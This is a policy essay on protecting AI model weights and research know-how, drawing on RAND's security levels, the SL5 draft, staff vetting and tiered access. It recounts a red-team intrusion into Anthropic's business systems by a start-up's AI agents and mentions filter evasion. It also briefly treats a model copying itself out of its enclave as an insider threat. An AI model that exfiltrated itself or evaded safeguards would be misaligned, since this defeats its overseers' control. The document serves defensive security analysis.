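*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this problem. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. These fall into nine classes: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing those controls, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, tapping data or isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The researchers found real cases of most of the 38 methods being used against digital systems.

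RAND then defined five classes of attacker by skill and resources. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class. Eight of the methods were probably beyond amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
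| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, guards at data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies, access only through a narrow software interface, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during computation, four independent layers |
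| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The number of routes matters because closing one leaves the others open. If a developer had a 95% chance of defeating each class of attack, and an attacker tried all nine independently, the developer would have only a 63% chance of defeating them all. Adding layers of defense to a route makes theft less likely. If a route has four independent layers and each fails one time in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through. Real layers are rarely this independent, since a single administrator's account or a supplier's faulty update may open several at once.

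RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether limits on output work at all and whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

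RAND also declined to say which models need which level. A developer that thinks its model is WMD-class should plan for state thieves, which means going beyond SL3, even if it doesn't expect those states to use the model for mass killing. A state with its own weapons scientists might gain little from a model whose main danger is biological, but it could lose a stolen copy to terrorists who would misuse it. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, relied on a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

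AI has also made the lower classes of attacker stronger since 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security, reports that the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A criminal gang with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat AISI's cyber range with its safeguards off, could attempt attacks that RAND's experts expected only from states. A developer that built its defences for SL3 in 2024 may therefore need parts of SL4 to stop the same gang now. A design basis threat for AI would need revising much more often than the nuclear one.

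### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) work out what RAND's top level would require in practice. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that has drawn on security staff from frontier developers. The first version, a preliminary draft from March 2026, adapts 43 security controls from the US government's general catalogue, in 10 families ranging from access control to the supply chain.

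The draft effectively sets a design basis threat, though it doesn't use the term. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use whatever access their government has built up over decades.

The task force wanted to start with whatever takes longest (buildings, hardware and a trustworthy workforce), so it left most ordinary security controls for later versions. A company can change its password rules quickly, but a chip maker has to design security features into a chip before production begins, and a data centre needs its shielding planned before construction. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, which OpenAI expects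 to do by 2028, so even a developer that started now might finish only just in time.

Under the draft, a developer would move its most sensitive work to a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within that network would hold the protected models and every machine that runs or trains them. Each enclave would sit in a single facility and run only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the cap because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. They add that the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

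The buildings would follow American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material, with unbroken walls, almost no windows and interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a skilled spy can use to extract data, so the cabinets around the chips would have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The agencies' rules also require a response to an alarm within five minutes where secret material lies in the open, and within 15 where staff have locked it in approved containers. A thief copying at 10 gigabits a second could take more than half of a 2-terabyte model in 15 minutes, so the cap on outgoing data would have to delay the thief until responders arrive, as a safe does for paper documents.

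These requirements would change how researchers work each day. Many are used to experimenting on a model interactively, changing a line of code and running it again. The draft forbids this inside an enclave, where every program would need to be tested and signed before it could access the weights. It would also ban phones, cameras, microphones and video calls from the secure area. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting would need an escort. Researchers could still run quick experiments on the wider isolated network, in confined machines without direct access to the weights.

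New training data would wait in a separate staging area for screening, because an attacker may have planted material in it that corrupts the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a skilled attacker. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because enclaves at different sites could not connect directly and large transfers would require encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers might carry each day's training updates between sites.

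The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any real assurance. They regard a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to that danger to later versions. Many of the defences against spies would help, but a model that works inside the enclave is already past the outer ones.

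### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers publish little about their security, partly because a detailed description would help attackers. When Anthropic applied stronger protection to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy covered theft by criminal and terrorist groups but not by states that specifically targeted the company. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it limited outgoing data and allowed only approved software to run. RAND places both measures at SL4, but it calls for limiting outgoing data in the hardware, whereas Anthropic does so in the network.

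The essay finds that OpenAI's promise to protect Critical models during development lacks detail, as do similar promises across the industry. By January 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had reviewed developers' commitments and found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

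Outside estimates are a little more specific, although none is based on a published audit. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were much further behind. She added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the industry at roughly SL3. If both estimates are right, developers have improved but still could not reliably stop a state that targeted them.

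Several lapses in the spring of 2026 suggest that even a rating of SL3 may be too high. In March, a badly configured website system revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, getting around Anthropic's restrictions on who could use it. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights.

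The essay recommends starting with the models that developers use internally, some of which are more dangerous than any they sell. These include versions that don't refuse requests, versions that are better at hacking, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Developers would list all their internal models, assess each one and give the riskiest at least SL4 protection. This order seems sensible because internal models don't have to serve millions of customers, so they are easier to isolate. The list would also give developers something like a nuclear site's inventory. Anthropic has published a partial list, but it groups variants under the name of the model they came from.

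### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences from outside. Former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded it months earlier to sell AI security tools. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, cites Cathedral's account in the Washington Post that its AI agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used and, in less than 12 hours, reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the Post. In a draft of its findings, Cathedral warned American companies that ordinary flaws in office software could endanger even the most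 advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but gave a milder account. It said the researchers had spent days trying and failing to break into its own software, then turned to other companies' tools. They reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

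The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, and says it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the programme's rules, did not fully disclose what it had done and exaggerated the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but said many companies struggle with the same risk.

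The claims about timing are compatible if Cathedral counted its 12 hours from when it turned to the outside software. Both companies also have an interest in how people see the incident, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Neither account describes an attempt to reach the weights, so the incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards them.

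The intrusion is better evidence about response times. Anthropic acted on the same day, but the agents had already read the business data. A same-day response would easily stop a thief copying weights out at 1 megabit a second, but would come far too late at 10 gigabits. The intrusion also shows why RAND treats attacks through suppliers as a separate class. A foreign intelligence service trying to steal weights could use salary details and internal messages to decide whom to bribe or impersonate.

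### Cost, speed and government help

IFP's essay, some of whose authors helped create RAND's scale, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a $30 billion site would cost about 3.5% of the company's value. That is a large expense, but not obviously disproportionate for a company that believes it owns something comparable to a nuclear weapon.

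Slower research may be a larger burden, though estimates of it are only qualitative. RAND expected SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than lower levels would. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict compartmentalisation of American secret programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She added that government clearances take too long, that much of the technical staff is foreign, and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

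Some invented numbers show why a company might hesitate to improve its security. Suppose that a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and that better security slows its research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the security is commercially worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. That calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do to everyone else. IFP argues more generally that companies bear only a fraction of the damage from a theft, and that any company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't will fall behind them.

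Besides money or common rules, developers may need the government's help because some security measures are beyond a private company's abilities. A private employer can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a security service can, and the best American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command carry out realistic attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't match. RAND also thought that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

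Nuclear practice supports the case for government help more strongly than these writers mention. Since 1967, a federal rule has excused American reactor operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments. Operators must defend against the armed attackers described in the design basis threat, the attack scenario set by regulators, while the armed forces defend against hostile states. SL5 would require a private company to withstand the priority operations of the most capable states, which American law has never required of a nuclear power plant.

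Government involvement doesn't guarantee secrecy. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches. The government would own the full-scale sites IFP proposes, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the national laboratories. A developer that moved its best model to one of these sites would be better protected from foreign spies but would lose some independence from its own government. IFP would begin with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. These would test the technology and could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous after training. The pilots are worth building even for someone who distrusts the larger plan, because they would measure costs and lost speed that are now only guesses.

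### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Someone who steals weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so the kind of inventory check that nuclear inspectors use would find nothing missing. The developer has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it later in logs that the thief may have altered. RAND notes that the most skilled groups usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that has seen no sign of theft therefore has weaker evidence that nothing was stolen than a plant operator whose plutonium is all accounted for.

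Police can recover stolen nuclear material, as they did in Prague in 1994 when they seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They can't be sure of recovering stolen model weights, because someone may have copied the file again. When Meta's language model leaked in 2023, copies spread online and the company could not retrieve them. Guards at a nuclear site can still chase a thief who has escaped, but once a complete copy of the weights has left, a developer can do little except warn the likely victims. Detecting and delaying a theft in progress therefore matters even more for weights than for plutonium.

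A model is useful only when it runs, so its weights can't stay locked in a vault for decades as plutonium can. Chips need the decrypted weights to produce an answer, which means that encrypting the stored file protects the weights only between uses. Confidential computing reduces the risk during use by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. Nearly all of RAND's experts wanted developers to adopt it. But Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack.

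Serving customers makes isolation even harder. RAND's design for SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", which is how a developer earns its money. RAND hoped engineers would develop a sealed device that could run a model without releasing its weights, much as banks use sealed modules to guard cryptographic keys. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a developer could run models for users at SL5 at all. Until engineers solve that problem, a developer that wants the highest level of protection for a model will have to keep it off the internet and sell access to a less dangerous one.

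## Vetting staff and protecting research know-how

Some engineers need access to a model's weights to train the model and repair the machines it runs on, and any of them could steal the weights, take a bribe or come under pressure from a foreign state. The developer also has to protect what they know, because a rival that learns how a company trains its models can build one without taking anything from a server. Nuclear and biological facilities have dealt with disloyal and unstable employees for decades, but know-how is harder to guard than plutonium or anthrax spores.

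### Checks on nuclear and laboratory staff

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, runs a Human Reliability Program for the people closest to bombs and bomb material. Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes it as "a system of continuous evaluation" to identify people whose judgment or reliability may be impaired, for instance by mental illness, heavy drinking or drug use. It covers contractors as well as government staff. *General requirements for HRP certification*, in the same code, requires a "Q" clearance, the department's equivalent of top secret. Employees have also long had to undergo medical and psychological assessments, a yearly review by their supervisor, and random drug and alcohol tests. According to the department's *Human Reliability Program*, a notice about revising the rules, an employee whose reliability is in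 question can have a hearing, after which the department revokes or restores the certification.

A clearance mainly assesses loyalty, whereas this programme also assesses whether a loyal person is still fit for the work. That matters to an AI developer because a trusted engineer can fall into debt or despair years after passing a background check.

People who handle nuclear weapons also follow a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person in the pair must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 employees at an AI company would steal a model if given the chance. If 500 people have access, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them would steal it. Cutting the list to 30 lowers the chance to 3%. If the company instead requires two people to act together and pairs them at random, only about one pair in a million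 would consist of two such people. Real pairs are less reliable, because friends can conspire and a bored colleague may stop watching.

The FBI's check on people who work with select agents covers much less than the nuclear programme does. The FBI searches official records for anything that automatically bars a person under federal law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution, or citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism (unless the person is a US permanent resident). It repeats the check at least every three years. For the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report concerns.

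### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case.

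In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that the science alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. The genetic analysis was consistent with the FBI's claim that they came from a flask in Ivins's care, but did not prove that claim. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case.

If the FBI was right, vetting failed more than once. Ivins held a security clearance despite a psychiatric history that a panel of outside experts later said should have disqualified him. Much of that history was in records that nobody followed up. He also kept his access for years after the attacks, despite the stricter checks that Congress introduced in response. The FBI emphasized the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed, which a two-person rule would have prevented. If the FBI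 was wrong, the sender has never been caught.

An AI developer could apply these safeguards fairly directly to staff who can move weights or switch off a model's refusals, by vetting them, continuing to check on them and requiring them to work in pairs. But pairing controls only what people do at work, and a researcher who has learned a better way to train a model still has that knowledge outside work.

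### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others include better ways to adjust a model after its main training and cheaper ways to run it.

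These insights are valuable because they replace computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in technique halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief whose own methods are *m* months behind the stolen ones would therefore need only a fraction

*f* = 2^(−*m*/8)

of the computing power used before. With a two-year gap, *f* is one eighth, so a training run that would have cost $800 million would cost $100 million. This rate is an average over many improvements, and a single stolen document would rarely contain two years' worth of them.

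Stolen weights can be used immediately but go out of date, while stolen know-how can improve every later model, though only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Techniques applied after the main training are a partial exception, because a small group can afford to use many of them on a model with open weights. A company that mainly fears terrorism should perhaps guard these techniques more closely than an expensive advance that only a state or a large rival could exploit.

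A developer can keep model weights on a few servers, but a research insight may exist in code, slides, chat messages and several people's memories at once. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit a second would delay the theft of a large model by months, but a 500-word description of an insight, about 3,000 bytes, would get out in 24 milliseconds. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

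The researchers list 44 ways to steal research know-how. They took 38 from RAND's list of ways to steal model weights and added six: coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees, spying from outside a building, spying from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that makes a model reveal secrets.

The 20 experts consulted worried most about human spies and careless talk. They thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses involving exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. They also worried that an internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another. At a company where AI agents do much of the research, each agent therefore needs permissions no broader than those of the person using it.

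Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, and most of the others specialised in security or espionage. Their views on how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than their views on how much the precautions would slow research.

### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for know-how, aimed at the same classes of attacker as RAND's SL1 to SL5 for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A developer may choose different levels for its weights and its know-how, but it still has to protect the weights because they can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

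| Level | Main rules for staff | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure logins and monitoring of important computers | Any employee can read any team's work |
| 2 | Security training, exit procedures, a channel for whistleblowers | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, by custom |
| 3 | Screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers |
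| 4 | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, searches on leaving secure areas | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to approve access to the most sensitive work |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Separate buildings and suppliers, with staff in the top compartments confined to one |

At level 4 the rules begin to affect employees' private lives. The company reviews what they publish, including on social media, and lets them work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. It requires people in sensitive jobs to take holidays, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything odd. It also gives different people slightly different versions of a secret document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Conversations about the most sensitive work take place in soundproof rooms, and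 shielding keeps radio signals from leaving certain rooms and machines.

At level 5, staff may not discuss protected techniques outside approved areas. The work moves to isolated buildings that follow the intelligence-agency rules used in the SL5 draft. The company may forbid some employees to travel to places where a foreign intelligence service might approach them. It would probably need the state's help with clearances.

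Level 4 also calls for a programme that combines door records, travel and the content of messages to look for signs of spying. Most of the people it flags will be innocent. If a company with 2,000 employees and one spy flags 1% of its staff each year, about 20 people will face questions, and the spy may not be among them. A developer that monitors its staff this way should also offer hearings like the Department of Energy's. Otherwise it will drive away honest employees and perhaps create the resentment that the monitoring is meant to detect.

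### What one research team would know

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret knowledge so that each person knows only what their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company where one team has invented a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. A researcher on another team, which chooses the training data, needs to know how the savings depend on the data.

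In a company that doesn't compartmentalize information, a researcher asks a colleague about a recipe, and the colleague pastes the whole thing into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. The researcher downloads it to her laptop. An intruder who breaks into the account of anyone in the channel can now steal it.

At level 3 the recipe belongs to a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, and she never sees its files. Someone in ALPINE writes her a summary of how the savings change with different data, leaving out the techniques and settings. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. Her team then knows how its choice of data affects the savings but not how the recipe works. An intruder who took over all the team's computers would get only the summary and the team's own work.

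At level 5 her team works in a separate building and doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE, so she can't ask anyone there. She sends her question through an office whose staff handle requests without seeing the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. She gets roughly the same information as at level 3, but probably later and with little chance to follow up. If a foreign intelligence service recruited her, she could reveal only her own compartment's work and the summaries it had received.

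But a patient spy who asked enough harmless questions might piece together much of the recipe from the summaries, so somebody has to consider each request together with the earlier ones. The company also needs a few executives who know enough about every compartment to decide what to build next. Compartments make these executives and their meeting rooms more attractive targets.

### The OpenAI arrest

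On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October.

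Prosecutors allege that he hid the device around 28 September in a room he had no authority to enter. They also say he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. The company fired him and said it had seen no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

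He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). His lawyer has defended him in public (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

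OpenAI's assurance about weights and source code is of limited comfort, whoever hid the recorder, because a microphone picks up what executives say, which may include the know-how that is hardest to protect. The company found the device fairly quickly, within about two days. But the room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, and a person without permission could apparently get in. Soundproofing would not have helped against a recorder already inside, but a better lock and regular searches might have, and they cost very little.

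In an earlier case, the Department of Justice announced in March 2024 the indictment of a Google engineer, whom it accused of copying documents containing AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. Level 3 controls on files and unusual behaviour are meant to catch this kind of copying.

### Foreign staff, spies and the harm of secrecy

Strict vetting could exclude many of the people who do the research. Level 5 would restrict the most sensitive know-how to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who came from abroad have since become citizens, but a developer that applied the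 level 5 rule to all its research would still lose many of its best people, possibly to foreign competitors. It could instead limit the rule to a few compartments, or follow the select-agent system, which bars citizens of a few countries and otherwise judges people individually.

Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Soviet intelligence had several sources in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, was a German-born physicist whom the British had cleared. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed on secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory, were born in New York.

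The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these leaks show how little secrecy can achieve. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his argument that even if an AI developer were as well guarded as Los Alamos, its main ideas would leak at a similar rate and rivals would stay close behind. The leader would then have very little time to make a powerful system safe before others had one, so Ord rejects plans that leave safety research until the last moment.

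Los Alamos is an imperfect test of compartmentalisation, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists be free to discuss one another's work. Fuchs and Hall both benefited from that openness. The Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals AI know-how likewise still needs chips. Ord's argument is a good reason not to depend on secrecy, but imperfect secrecy can gain some time.

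Secrecy can do harm even when it works. In a 2021 study of early nuclear diplomacy, which Hatz also reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. It damaged deliberation in the Manhattan Project. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew too little about the bomb to realise that they were storing uranium in ways that might start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that Los Alamos had to insist on telling them.

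An AI company could make a similar mistake. If a data team never sees the training recipe, it may not realise that its data, combined with the recipe, will give a model a dangerous ability. Safety staff with access to every compartment could look for such problems, but that access would make them targets for spies too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that strong security is expensive and disruptive. The experts generally didn't dispute these drawbacks or the need for security, but they disagreed about whether a given company's know-how was worth the disruption. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded and soundproof rooms essential, while some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted the rooms were worth the money.

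The researchers argue that companies deterred by these burdens can still adopt the lower levels with little difficulty. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and many developers have probably reached them already. Level 3 is more of a nuisance, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. Most of the objections about foreign staff, travel and slow research apply to levels 4 and 5, so they are weak reasons to put off the first three.

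Level 3 is not designed to stop state intelligence services, though, so techniques that could help someone build a WMD-class model need at least level 4. As with weights, the strongest protection can take years to set up, but rivals may rediscover a technique within months. The company therefore has to plan this protection for the know-how it expects to have in a few years, before it can be sure how dangerous that know-how will be.

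## Controlling who may use the model

A company can interview every employee who works with its model's weights, but it knows very little about most of its customers. American laboratories have a similar problem when a scientist they have never met asks for a sample of a dangerous microbe, and the law doesn't leave it to them to decide whether to send one.

Suppose a university wants to study the plague bacterium, which is a select agent. It applies to register with the Federal Select Agent Program by filling in *APHIS/CDC Form 1* with details of the building, the agents, the work, and everyone who might have access to the agents. If officials approve, they issue a certificate. According to the program's *FAQ* on registration, the certificate names the agents, activities, people and places it covers, so the university has to amend it before a new student can join the work. A few experiments,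 such as making the bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate permission.

Officials must still authorise each transfer of bacteria to the university in advance, and the university has to report that the sample arrived. A scientist who carries a sample across town by hand needs the same authorisation and must have passed the FBI's check, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on transfers. If the laboratory later breaks the rules, officials can revoke its registration and tell it what to do with its stock.

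### What a developer can check, record and undo

AI developers have more options than a laboratory supplier does, and they usually combine several. Tiered access means giving different users different models or abilities, according to who they are and what they need.

| Way of limiting use | What the developer checks | What it can record | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | Its own staff and AI agents | Every use, if it logs its own work | It can switch the model off, but can't reverse damage already done outside |
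| Admit named organisations | The organisation's work and security, but seldom each employee | Requests and answers on the organisation's account | Future access |
| Verify individual customers | Identity, and perhaps profession | Requests and answers linked to a real person | Future access, unless the person returns under another name |
| Refuse or filter requests | The content of each request, whoever sends it | Which requests set off the filter | It can tighten the filter, but can't take back an answer |
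| Send risky requests to a weaker model | The same content | The same requests, and the weaker model's answers | The same, though an innocent user still gets some help |
| Publish the weights | Nothing | Downloads from its own site at most | Nothing |

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more control, in one respect, than the officials who regulate select agents. Once a university receives plague bacteria, it can grow more, and a dishonest scientist could hide a vial. Customers of a hosted model receive only answers to their questions, not the model itself, and the developer can end their access in seconds.

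A laboratory describes its work in writing before it gets anything, but a developer mostly has to guess a customer's purpose from the wording of a request. Determined users can sometimes evade filters, so a developer also needs records that let it find and ban those users afterwards.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic made a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, which gave companies and foundations responsible for widely used software early access so that they could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organisations took part at first, including the launch partners Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Project Glasswing*, a set of outside notes on the model's published safety assessment, explains that Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but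 did not block their requests, because a filter that stopped the model from attacking software would have prevented them from using it to find flaws.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was admitting about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

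These criteria resemble those for registering a laboratory, since they cover both the reason for access and the security of the site. But a select-agent certificate names each person, while a developer that admits a whole organisation lets that organisation choose the users. Microsoft alone has more than 200,000 employees. The reported misuse of a contractor's access that spring showed the weakness of this arrangement.

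The programme was also small compared with the need. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme's 200 or so partners would be 0.1 per cent of them.

### A public version with filters

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. In fact, only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards such a model would need. At the release it called its new safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had presumably almost finished them a week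 earlier, but Anthropic itself decided that they were good enough.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to its Glasswing partners on the same day, but the two models have different filters. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests, alongside the main model. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

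At launch, Fable 5's biology filter passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, whereas earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. One reason Anthropic gave was a test on viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Models of this class were better than specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the virus's outer shell, and a similar skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic accepted that the filter would frustrate honest biologists for a while.

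Anthropic therefore offered, or planned to offer, three versions of one model:

- Fable 5, with all the filters, for the public.
- Mythos 5 with the cyber filters lifted, for vetted defenders.
- A version with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cyber filters in place, for a small number of life-science researchers.

Approving customers for specific capabilities is better than having a single class of trusted customer who gets everything. The select-agent rules work similarly, in that a laboratory registered for plague bacteria is not thereby entitled to Ebola virus.

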